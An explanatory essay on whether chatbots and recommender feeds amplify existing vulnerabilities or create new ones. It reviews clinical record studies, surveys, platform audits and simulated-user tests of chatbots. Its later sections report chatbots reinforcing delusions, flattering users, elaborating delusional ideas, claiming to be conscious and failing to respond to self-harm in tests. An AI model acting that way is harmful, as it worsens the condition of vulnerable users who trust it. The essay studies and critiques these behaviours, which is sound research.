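Suicide researchers face this problem in "psychological autopsies", in which they interview people who knew the deceased. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* relied on the accounts of parents, who tend to remember a dead child positively and to forget or deny problems, but who may also overreport depression because it helps them explain the death. The study also included young people who had died in accidents. On some measures, both groups of dead children seemed to have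 had fewer problems than living children in the community, so bereaved parents probably underreport problems whatever the cause of death. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* raises the opposite concern, that informants may dwell on impulsive or aggressive behaviour after a suicide. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, both sides also have money at stake in the answer.

People misremember their own past as well. Patten (2009) used a Canadian survey that had interviewed the same people every two years since 1994, and concluded in *Accumulation of major depressive episodes over time in a prospective study* that memory-based estimates of lifetime depression are too low. An overall rate can also be correct when many individuals are misclassified. *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* found that reports from childhood and interviews at age 18 gave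 similar overall rates of maltreatment but identified largely different people. A chatbot study that sorts users into "disposed" and "not disposed" this badly will usually make the chatbot's effects on the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Why a first episode is not a new disposition

A first episode of psychosis often follows a long period of milder symptoms. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, used software to search the notes of 1,545 patients in South London for signs of illness before their first episode. They left out the final six months, when the episode might already have begun. About 85% of the patients had at least one earlier psychotic symptom on record, and the average patient's symptoms went back roughly two years before the episode was recognised. Yet the local service for people at high risk of psychosis had picked up only 8%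 of the patients.

The 85% doesn't apply to everyone with a first episode, because only 32% of the area's first-episode patients had records that went back far enough, and these patients had already sought help for something. On average, about 11% of the software's hits for a given symptom were also wrong. In *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, a similar search found no early signs in 3,660 of 26,975 patients, or 14%. Some people may fall ill without warning, though others may not have told anyone about their symptoms.

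Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed, when he was referred for treatment, that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". His heavy chatbot use came later. A school counsellor had also treated him for social anxiety. Without this history, a newspaper could easily present him as a catalyst case, because it was his first episode and he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot.

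Symptoms that appear before a diagnosis may still have begun after the person started using a chatbot. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, those who gave a figure had used the chatbot for a median of 12 months. If a doctor noted a patient's suspicions six months before the diagnosis, the chatbot could already have helped to cause them.

A clinician can sometimes rule out several other explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he had severe mania and believed that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, no history of drug use and no sign of physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time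 job. These findings are much better evidence that a new disposition was created than a report that only says "none reported" about the patient's history. They still can't rule out bipolar disorder, which often begins at about his age and leaves people well between episodes.

### The Vanderbilt and Danish records

The Vanderbilt study by Bergson and colleagues depends on what clinicians happened to write down. The team searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the remaining notes. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

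Of the 28 patients with worsened psychosis, 17 (61%) were in a first episode, yet the raters classed 18 (64%) as amplifier cases and only three (11%) as catalyst cases. These figures are compatible because "first episode" meant that clinicians had noted the AI use during the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. By then, a patient could have had symptoms for years or had a different illness. Of the 28, 25 (89%) had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. The published table doesn't date these prescriptions, so some may have been for the episode itself. But 16 of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, including at least 5 of those in a first episode.

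The 89% figure does little to distinguish the 28 from the other patients, because everyone in the database had received mental health care. The share with a history of medication was 94% among the neutral users and 86% among patients who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use. The 28 stood out because more of them were in a first episode. That share was only 18% and 29% in the other two groups. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the study's co-author Julia Sheffield suggests that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If that draws them to chatbots, the pattern would reflect selection followed by amplification. Alternatively, clinicians may look harder for a trigger in a first episode than in a later one, and so write more about the chatbot.

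The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concluded that AI "most often exacerbated an existing condition". This conclusion summarizes the raters' labels, and the raters couldn't see how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The published version acknowledges that nobody has clinically validated the rating system. It also doesn't report when each patient started using a chatbot, so some "preexisting" symptoms may have begun after that. Some of the three catalyst patients may also have had earlier symptoms that nobody recorded.

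Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had earlier done a similar search in Denmark, which Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*. They searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 126 patients and judged that 38 had experienced potentially harmful consequences. These involved delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for companionship or to learn about their symptoms.

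The Danish team sorted the 38 cases by type of symptom, not by whether the patient had that symptom before using a chatbot, so their count can't show whether chatbots amplified existing symptoms or created new ones. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", since clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. He is probably right about the number of harmed patients, but the notes must also leave out many patients who used chatbots without coming to harm. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots to greater awareness among staff.

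### Scott Alexander's survey

Hospital records leave out people who never received psychiatric care. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, learned about some of them by asking his readers about friends and relatives. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he invited readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. Of the 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said that they or someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He then sorted the 60 cases that were clear enough to code and seemed to fit.

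| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness, including bipolar disorder | 19 |
| Not psychotic before, but had major risk factors | 19 |
| No risk factors mentioned; became eccentric but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No risk factors mentioned; became fully psychotic | 6 |

Alexander concludes that psychosis in someone without prior risk factors is uncommon, at 10% of cases. But if strange new beliefs count as harm even when the person otherwise functions well, the cases in which AI may have created a new disposition rise from 6 to 22, or 37%.

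He tested his method by asking respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This supports his estimate of how common the cases are, but not his sorting of them, because people know a friend's name but may not know that he took antipsychotics at 19. Respondents mentioned a psychotic illness or a major risk factor in 38 of the 60 cases. If that is 70% of the true number, as in the worked example, then about 54 people had such a history and 6 did not. If it is 63%, all 60 had one.

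Hindsight could also bias answers in the opposite direction. Alexander counted an obsession with conspiracy theories as a major risk factor, and a respondent is more likely to think of a friend's odd opinions once the friend has become delusional. Answers also depend on how well the respondent knows the person. Alexander has a relative who uses chatbots to work on his own theory of quantum evolution. Someone who knew the relative less well might think the chatbot had given him the idea, but he had it long before.

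### What the mix of histories leaves out

Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's history, these three studies would not measure amplification and creation. In the earlier invented example of a million users, the chatbot raises yearly cases from 200 to 300 among disposed people and from 99 to 198 among everyone else. A hospital that saw all 498 cases would find a prior disposition in 60% of them. If the chatbot had no effect, it would see 299 cases and find a prior disposition in 67%.

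We would expect most patients to have a history even if chatbots did nothing, because people with a disposition fall ill more often anyway. The 64% of amplifier cases at Vanderbilt and the 63% of Alexander's cases with a known illness or risk factor therefore don't show that chatbots mainly harm vulnerable people. Counting only the cases that chatbots caused wouldn't solve the problem, because the group without the disposition is so much larger that it can supply half of those cases even if the added risk for each member is tiny.

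To estimate the effect in each group, researchers also need to know how many people with and without the disposition used a chatbot and stayed well, and how often similar people who didn't use one fell ill. They can't get these numbers from the Vanderbilt comparison groups, because everyone in them had psychosis.

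## Auditing recommender systems

Feeds adapt to their users, so a feed full of diet videos could come from the user's interest in dieting, from the system, or from both. Even a complete history of the user does not show what the feed added. To find out, researchers audit the system by recording what it recommends to accounts whose interests they know.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Earlier studies credited all such clicks to the recommender and estimated that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity. But someone who needs gloves may also need a hat, and might have searched for one anyway. Similarly, if a man clicks on 40 recommended conspiracy videos in a month and would have found 30 of them by himself,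 the recommender caused only the other 10 clicks.

### Simulated users that start from nothing

The simplest audit uses accounts with no history. A script simulates a user with a chosen interest, and the researchers record what the platform recommends as the script plays some videos and skips others. Because they wrote the script, they know the simulated user's preferences exactly.

Early audits of YouTube produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of them. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Brown and colleagues had real people log in and click on recommendations by a fixed rule, and found that the recommendations leaned centre-right whatever the user's politics.

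In a more recent audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues created 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. In the main comparison, 32 accounts each searched for and watched 25 videos that took one side of a polarising topic. For the next 15 days, they scrolled through TikTok's main feed, the For You page, for up to about an hour a day. A language model judged each video. The accounts watched to the end, liked and bookmarked any video that matched their assigned view or was about cooking, which served as a neutral topic, and they skipped everything else.

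The accounts' feeds depended heavily on the topic. The eight accounts interested in US politics got 5,117 political videos, which soon made up 60–80% of their feeds. The eight flat-earth accounts got 735 videos on their topic, the eight vaccine accounts 126 and the eight climate accounts only 6. Cooking videos eventually came to dominate the feeds of all three groups. Political accounts mostly received videos from their own side, in steady proportions, so their feeds matched their views without shifting in either direction. Four further accounts watched both sides of US politics, and their feeds drifted slightly towards left-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues think current events may partly explain this drift.

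The scripts helped cause the shift to cooking by watching and liking every cooking video they were shown, so the shift may not mean that the recommender limits misinformation. A real person fixated on vaccines might skip the cooking videos. New accounts may also get more varied recommendations than old ones. The 5,117 political videos show that TikTok responds to an interest in politics, but not how much political content the same user would have watched without the feed.

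### Donated histories of real users

Researchers can ask real users for their data instead of inventing a user's behaviour. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Blurring the Boundaries*. Participants download their data from TikTok and give the researchers the file, which lists every video they received. A program looks up each video's hashtags, which the researchers use to sort the videos into categories. They then compare the feeds with the participants' answers to a symptom questionnaire.

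According to the summary quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos than the comparison group's feeds. They also delivered 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which promote anorexia. Users whose feeds were more slanted towards these four categories tended to have more severe symptoms.

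An increase of 4,343% means about 44 times as many, but its importance depends on the starting point. If a healthy user received one toxic video a month, a user with an eating disorder would receive about 44. If a healthy user received one every ten months, the user with an eating disorder would receive four or five a month, out of an average of roughly 11,000 videos.

These figures alone can't show whether the feed reflects the illness or makes it worse. All 42 people were already ill, and people with anorexia probably linger on diet videos, which is enough to fill a feed with them. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, argue that the feed does more than reflect the illness, because people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to "like" dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. Both groups spent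 the same amount of time on TikTok. The researchers suspect a feedback loop driven by watch time.

Watch time is a sign of what a user wants, even if the user would rather not want it. For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (2025), Parnell, Hunt and colleagues interviewed 17 young women in Britain with experience of an eating disorder or disordered eating. Several described a strong urge to watch TikTok videos even when they felt that the videos did them no good. One said that she would watch a single video, knowing she shouldn't, and then get "more and more and more". TikTok gave her what she wanted if her preference is whatever she watches, but it added nearly all of what she saw if her preference is what she would choose on reflection. Auditors have to choose one of these definitions before they can separate the user's wishes from the system's contribution. The interviews can't show how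 common her experience is, because the researchers selected the 17 from a larger group for having talked about TikTok's effects on them.

A feed can also deliver harmful videos to someone who is looking for help. *Blurring the Boundaries* found that users who received many videos about recovery also received many that promoted eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after accounting for how much they used TikTok. TikTok may treat the two kinds of video as similar, or the most severely ill users may watch both.

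Studies that follow people over time could help establish whether disordered eating or exposure to related videos came first, but so far they are weak. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, which is what selection would produce. Their symptoms and engagement both rose. Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image, or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to detect most effects. NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* describes a six-month study of exposure and symptoms that the Melbourne group behind the TikTok data has also set up. There is therefore good evidence that feeds reflect eating disorders, but only weak evidence that feeds worsen them over months.

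### Counterfactual bots

Real histories show what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had behaved differently. Scripts can behave in any way a researcher likes but may resemble nobody. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a stretch of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from a real person's browsing history.
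2. Have four bots, each with a cleared YouTube account, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. Let one bot, the control, go on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. Let the other three choose their next 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
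5. Score every video by the political leaning of its channel, and subtract the average score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the control.

If the difference is positive, the person's own choices were more partisan than YouTube's recommendations.

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the firm Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Only 1.12% of the histories were mostly far-right, so the team oversampled them. Of the final 125 histories, 32 came from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right content. To save time, the bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, according to the study's 2023 preprint.

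Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing under all three rules. On a scale where zero is non-partisan, the estimated difference was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. The difference was small for centrists and much larger for heavy far-right viewers, because each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003. It stayed the same over the 60 steps, so there was no sign of a "rabbit hole" in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

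The same bots helped explain an older finding that people who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them later. Bots that watched the same run of videos and then followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real users. The run therefore seems to have marked a change in what the person wanted rather than triggered a flood of similar recommendations.

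Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how long a past interest affects recommendations. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar looked like a centrist's with either history length. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and after 90 videos it still showed a few far-right ones.

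The study concludes that users' preferences mainly determine what they watch. This goes further than the design allows, because the control bot copies a person who also saw recommendations. In an invented example, 3 of the 30 videos in a woman's sidebar are far-right, so a bot that picks at random watches 10% far-right videos. She seeks these videos out, and they make up 60% of her viewing. Without recommendations, she would have relied on searches and subscriptions, and the share would have been 40%. The study would compare 60% with 10% and find that recommendations are more moderate than she is. That is correct, but the recommendations still raised the far-right share of her viewing by 20 percentage points. In the notation used earlier, the control bot supplies Y(1), her viewing with recommendations, but no bot supplies Y(0), her viewing without them.

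The results also apply only to a particular period. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 and limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019, because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version. Their study is good evidence that YouTube did not lead passive viewers to extremes in 2023, but it can't show whether YouTube did so in 2016.

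### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, applied a similar idea to TikTok's mobile app. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok about its viewing and sent the same data from new accounts, instead of making each bot watch the same videos. To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than those of three blank accounts. Researchers can change one thing about a clone's behaviour and attribute any later difference in its feed to that change, apart from random variation.

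TikTok's feed adapted quickly to what accounts watched. Some accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 videos on it, and then kept watching such videos in their feeds. The topic made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos for cooking and sports betting each, and 38% for fitness. In accounts that skipped every video, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for sports betting and fitness.

The team then tested how well a user can get rid of a topic. In a first experiment with clones of a cooking account, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". Across 15 longer runs on all three topics, marking videos "Not Interested" worked better than skipping them in ten runs and about as well in the other five. The button is hard to find, though, because it sits in the "Share" menu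 or appears after a long press on the video.

Accounts that started watching a topic again after skipping it for 200 videos soon received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", and it matters for someone who is trying to avoid fitness videos while recovering from an eating disorder. But the comparison doesn't show that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, because a new account that starts watching fitness videos also gets more of them. To test whether TikTok had kept one, researchers would have to compare accounts that return to fitness videos with accounts that start watching them for the first time.

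### What a bot cannot show

An audit that uses bots measures what a system recommends to a user whose preferences stay fixed. If a bot's script sets its interest in dieting at 3 out of 10, that interest is still 3 after a thousand diet videos. A real girl's interest might rise from 3 to 6, and she would then linger on different videos and get a different feed. An audit can describe the feeds at 3 and at 6, but only research on people can show whether the feed at 3 moves anyone to 6.

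An audit of what a system recommends can mislead in both directions about the system's effect on users. A system might radicalize some users through months of repetition without ever recommending anything more extreme than they already watch. Another might recommend terrible videos that nearly everyone ignores. Amplification and creation are both changes in a person, so an audit of a feed or a chatbot can't detect either.

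The simplest way to study how videos affect viewers is to show people the videos. In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg showed young women TikTok videos that promote anorexia. The women's satisfaction with their bodies fell after seven to eight minutes, according to PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos*. It also fell in a control group whose videos had nothing to do with weight or looks, so the anorexia content can't account for the whole drop. Because the researchers chose the videos, the experiment doesn't show how the feed responds to the viewer.

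### Experiments that change people's feeds

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that the researchers built to look like YouTube. Participants chose their own videos, and the researchers changed only the recommendations. According to the 2023 working paper, which covers three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their political views and came back a week later to watch a first video on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered them four real YouTube videos to choose from, for up to five videos. For some participants, most of the recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides.

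The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on their attitudes. This is useful evidence because the slant was stronger than YouTube's own. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The working paper acknowledges that the design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible people, who are at issue in most cases of radicalization. If the videos had radicalized one participant in 1,000, the average attitude would hardly have changed.

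In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied a longer exposure on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited American users, asked which feed they had been using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

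| Change in percentage points | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. If the algorithm's influence lasted only as long as people used it, the second column would show the same effects as the first with opposite signs. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected this asymmetry.

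The likely explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, whom some users then followed. Those users kept seeing the activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Switching off an algorithm may not undo the effects it had when it was first switched on.

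Switching the algorithm on had a modest effect, moving people by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of all the policy and news questions. It didn't change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

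The content of the feed also seems to matter. In another experiment on X, during the 2024 election campaign, researchers moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. This affected how people felt about the other side. A commentator at Science Media Centre Spain thinks the result helps reconcile the mixed findings of earlier experiments, since changing only the ideological mix of a feed often does little. The commentator also warns that the researchers measured short-term effects at the most heated point of the campaign.

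### When an effect outlasts the exposure

An effect that continues after exposure ends suggests that the exposure has changed something lasting. An opinion that depends on a feed repeating it should disappear when the feed stops, so someone who still holds the opinion months later may have acquired a new disposition. According to Nature Asia's summary of the X experiment, the algorithm's effects persist after it is removed.

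The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared the effect of switching the algorithm on in one group with the effect of switching it off in a group of different people, and the groups differed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so most people in the smaller group had probably chosen the chronological one, and they may be easier to influence. The difference between the two effects is also less certain than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the published margins of error supports a difference for policy priorities and, narrowly, for views of Zelensky, but the difference for the Trump investigations could be due to chance.

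Even if the effect lasts after the algorithm is switched off, the exposure may not have ended. Someone who follows ten activists because of the algorithm still reads them every day on a chronological feed. The algorithm may have changed which accounts people follow without lastingly changing their dispositions. To test this, researchers could remove the new accounts from some people's lists and see whether their opinions return to what they were.

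Lasting change can also be amplification, if people who already leaned towards an opinion become more certain of it. Gauthier and colleagues find some sign of this, since the effect was larger for the harsher criticisms of the investigations, which fewer people agreed with. They infer that the effect was concentrated among more loyal Trump supporters. They asked about party allegiance before the experiment but about the investigations only afterwards, so they can't trace how individuals' views of the investigations changed.

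To test whether the algorithm creates an opinion, an experiment would have to start with people who measurably lacked it, switch the algorithm on for some of them, switch it off again, remove the accounts they followed while it was on, and ask them again months later. Suppose 1,000 people went through this while another 1,000, who also lacked the opinion at the start, stayed on the chronological feed. If 80 of the first group and 50 of the second held the opinion at the end, the algorithm would have created it, on balance, in about 30 people. Persistence alone proves little, because the 50 people in the second group also hold a new and perhaps lasting opinion, though they never used the algorithm during the experiment.

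## Testing chatbots with simulated users

Researchers can audit a chatbot with simulated users, much as they audit YouTube and TikTok with bots. They can score videos by channel or hashtag, but a chatbot writes new replies, so someone has to rate each one. The same message can also get a different reply the next time, and each reply depends on the conversation so far. Researchers can give several chatbots the same prewritten history, which makes the comparison fair. Or they can have a second language model play the user and react to each reply, which is closer to real use but makes every conversation different.

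### Varying the user's starting disposition

To separate amplification from creation, a test has to vary the simulated user's disposition at the start. Suppose the harmful idea is that the neighbours are spying on the user. A user with no disposition asks how to get on with new neighbours. A user with a slight one mentions that the lights next door often come on when she gets home, and a user with a strong one is certain that they are watching her. Raters then record whether the chatbot *introduces* a harmful idea that the user has not expressed, *follows* one that she has, or *resists* it by disputing it or suggesting help. Invented results for 100 conversations at each level might look like this:

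| Disposition at the start | Introduces | Follows | Resists | No harmful idea comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Slight | 6 | 34 | 60 | 0 |
| Strong | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Only the two introductions in the top row count towards creation. A chatbot that follows an idea may strengthen it, but the user raised the idea, so she already had at least a trace of the disposition. The introductions in the lower rows add new content to an existing suspicion, as ChatGPT did with the food receipt. Even the two in the top row might not create a disposition, because a real user might dismiss the suggestion.

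Small tests will often miss rare events. If a chatbot introduces a harmful idea in 2% of conversations with unsuspecting users, a test with 14 such conversations has a 75% chance of including no case where it does so. Researchers would need 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The closest published test is *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built simulated users from the Reddit posts of people who often wrote in forums about paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality, and of people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A language model imitated each person for 34 turns of conversation with a chatbot, and a classifier scored how delusional the language sounded, from 0 to 1. With GPT-5, the first group's scores averaged 0.75 and rose over time, while the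 second group's averaged 0.37 and fell slightly. Two smaller models gave similar results.

This looks like amplification without creation, but a language model that imitates a paranoid writer may drift further into paranoia on its own. In a variant of the study, the chatbot received the user's latest score, and scores in the first group fell, which is better evidence that the chatbot's replies matter. The study didn't record who raised an idea first, and conversations about cooking give a chatbot few chances to introduce a delusion.

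Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities. The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with users who had traits of psychosis or mania. It was significantly less concerning with healthy control users who made the same kinds of request. The chatbots may still have treated healthy users the same way, since praise for a grand plan is more worrying when the user is manic.

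### ChatGPT in the app and through the programming interface

Most audits use software to send messages directly to the model through its programming interface, or API, whereas ordinary users type into an app or website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic experiences, odd scientific theories and similar subjects. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns in each conversation. They ran each opening with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, once in the chat interface and once through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message by hand in the chat interface conversations.

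Two assistants graded each reply. They rated the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
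| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-5 did much better than ChatGPT-4o, but how much better depends on the interface. ChatGPT-4o's negative score was 6.5 times ChatGPT-5's through the API, but only 3.3 times in the chat interface, where people actually use it. In the app, OpenAI may add instructions, apply safety filters or switch to another model, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these explains the gap.

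Results can also change with the date of the test. In an earlier benchmark with the same 14 openings, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API in August 2025. By October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar margin, although the model's name had not changed.

Kirgis and colleagues told the simulated user to trust the chatbot and to be "willingly led" into delusional thinking, but not to lead. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot introduces delusions. But their category "delusion reinforcement" covers both treating a delusional premise as true and introducing problematic ideas, so the scores don't distinguish amplification from possible creation. Many of the openings were also already suspicious or manic. With open-ended intellectual questions, such as one about the brain's magnetic fields, ChatGPT-5 behaved much more like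 ChatGPT-4o. That could matter a great deal for whether chatbots create delusions, but only a few of the 14 openings were such questions.

### How a long history changes the replies

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models using the same conversation history. One of the researchers had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot took on a name and claimed to be conscious. The team gave each model none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a worrying new message from Lee, such as one about withdrawing from his family. The models continued as if they had written the earlier replies. Raters scored four risky behaviours from 0 to 3 in each of the 195 replies they analysed, and averaged these scores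 into a risk score.

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without history. GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns because it treated Lee's earlier messages as signs of illness. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 and also intervened more strongly once it had history. A single-message test would therefore have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was in a long conversation, and GPT-5.2 slightly less safe.

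These results come from one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study's adaptive script, but the researcher adapted Lee's messages only while creating the history, and all five models then received identical text. A bigger limitation is that GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's replies in that history, so the test shows how the models continue a delusional conversation but not whether they would have started one. *DelusionEval* (2026), which takes its histories from real transcripts, likewise found that longer histories increase several harmful behaviours.

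Unlike Kirgis and colleagues, Nicholls and colleagues scored following ("validation") and introducing ("elaboration") separately. GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for validation and 1.44 for elaboration, while Grok averaged 2.49 and 2.08. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that mostly validates is most dangerous to people already prone to delusions, while one that elaborates might also draw in people without the usual risk factors because they trust it. Their experiment can't test this, because Lee was vulnerable from the start and the messages without history were worrying too.

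### Simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits to cover self-harm and eating disorders. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Another model rated the replies against 22 safety criteria. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had a standing instruction that its user was a teenager and that safety came first.

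The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But when self-harm came up, the chatbots failed to respond properly in close to 75% of cases, with or without the instruction. They also missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. The 14 criteria for acute harm, which include eating-disorder behaviour, had a combined failure rate of 24.5% with the instruction.

These rates are higher than the risk in a single conversation because each scenario had about nine versions, and failing a criterion in any one of them counted as a failure. In matched conversations without the instruction, the rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the teenager accepted an offer of help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

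Many of the failures were omissions, such as not asking about an injury. Missing a warning sign may prolong a crisis, but it does not create one. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) reviews another test, in which a chatbot responded with harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old. The user was already struggling with self-harm, so this result also concerns amplification.

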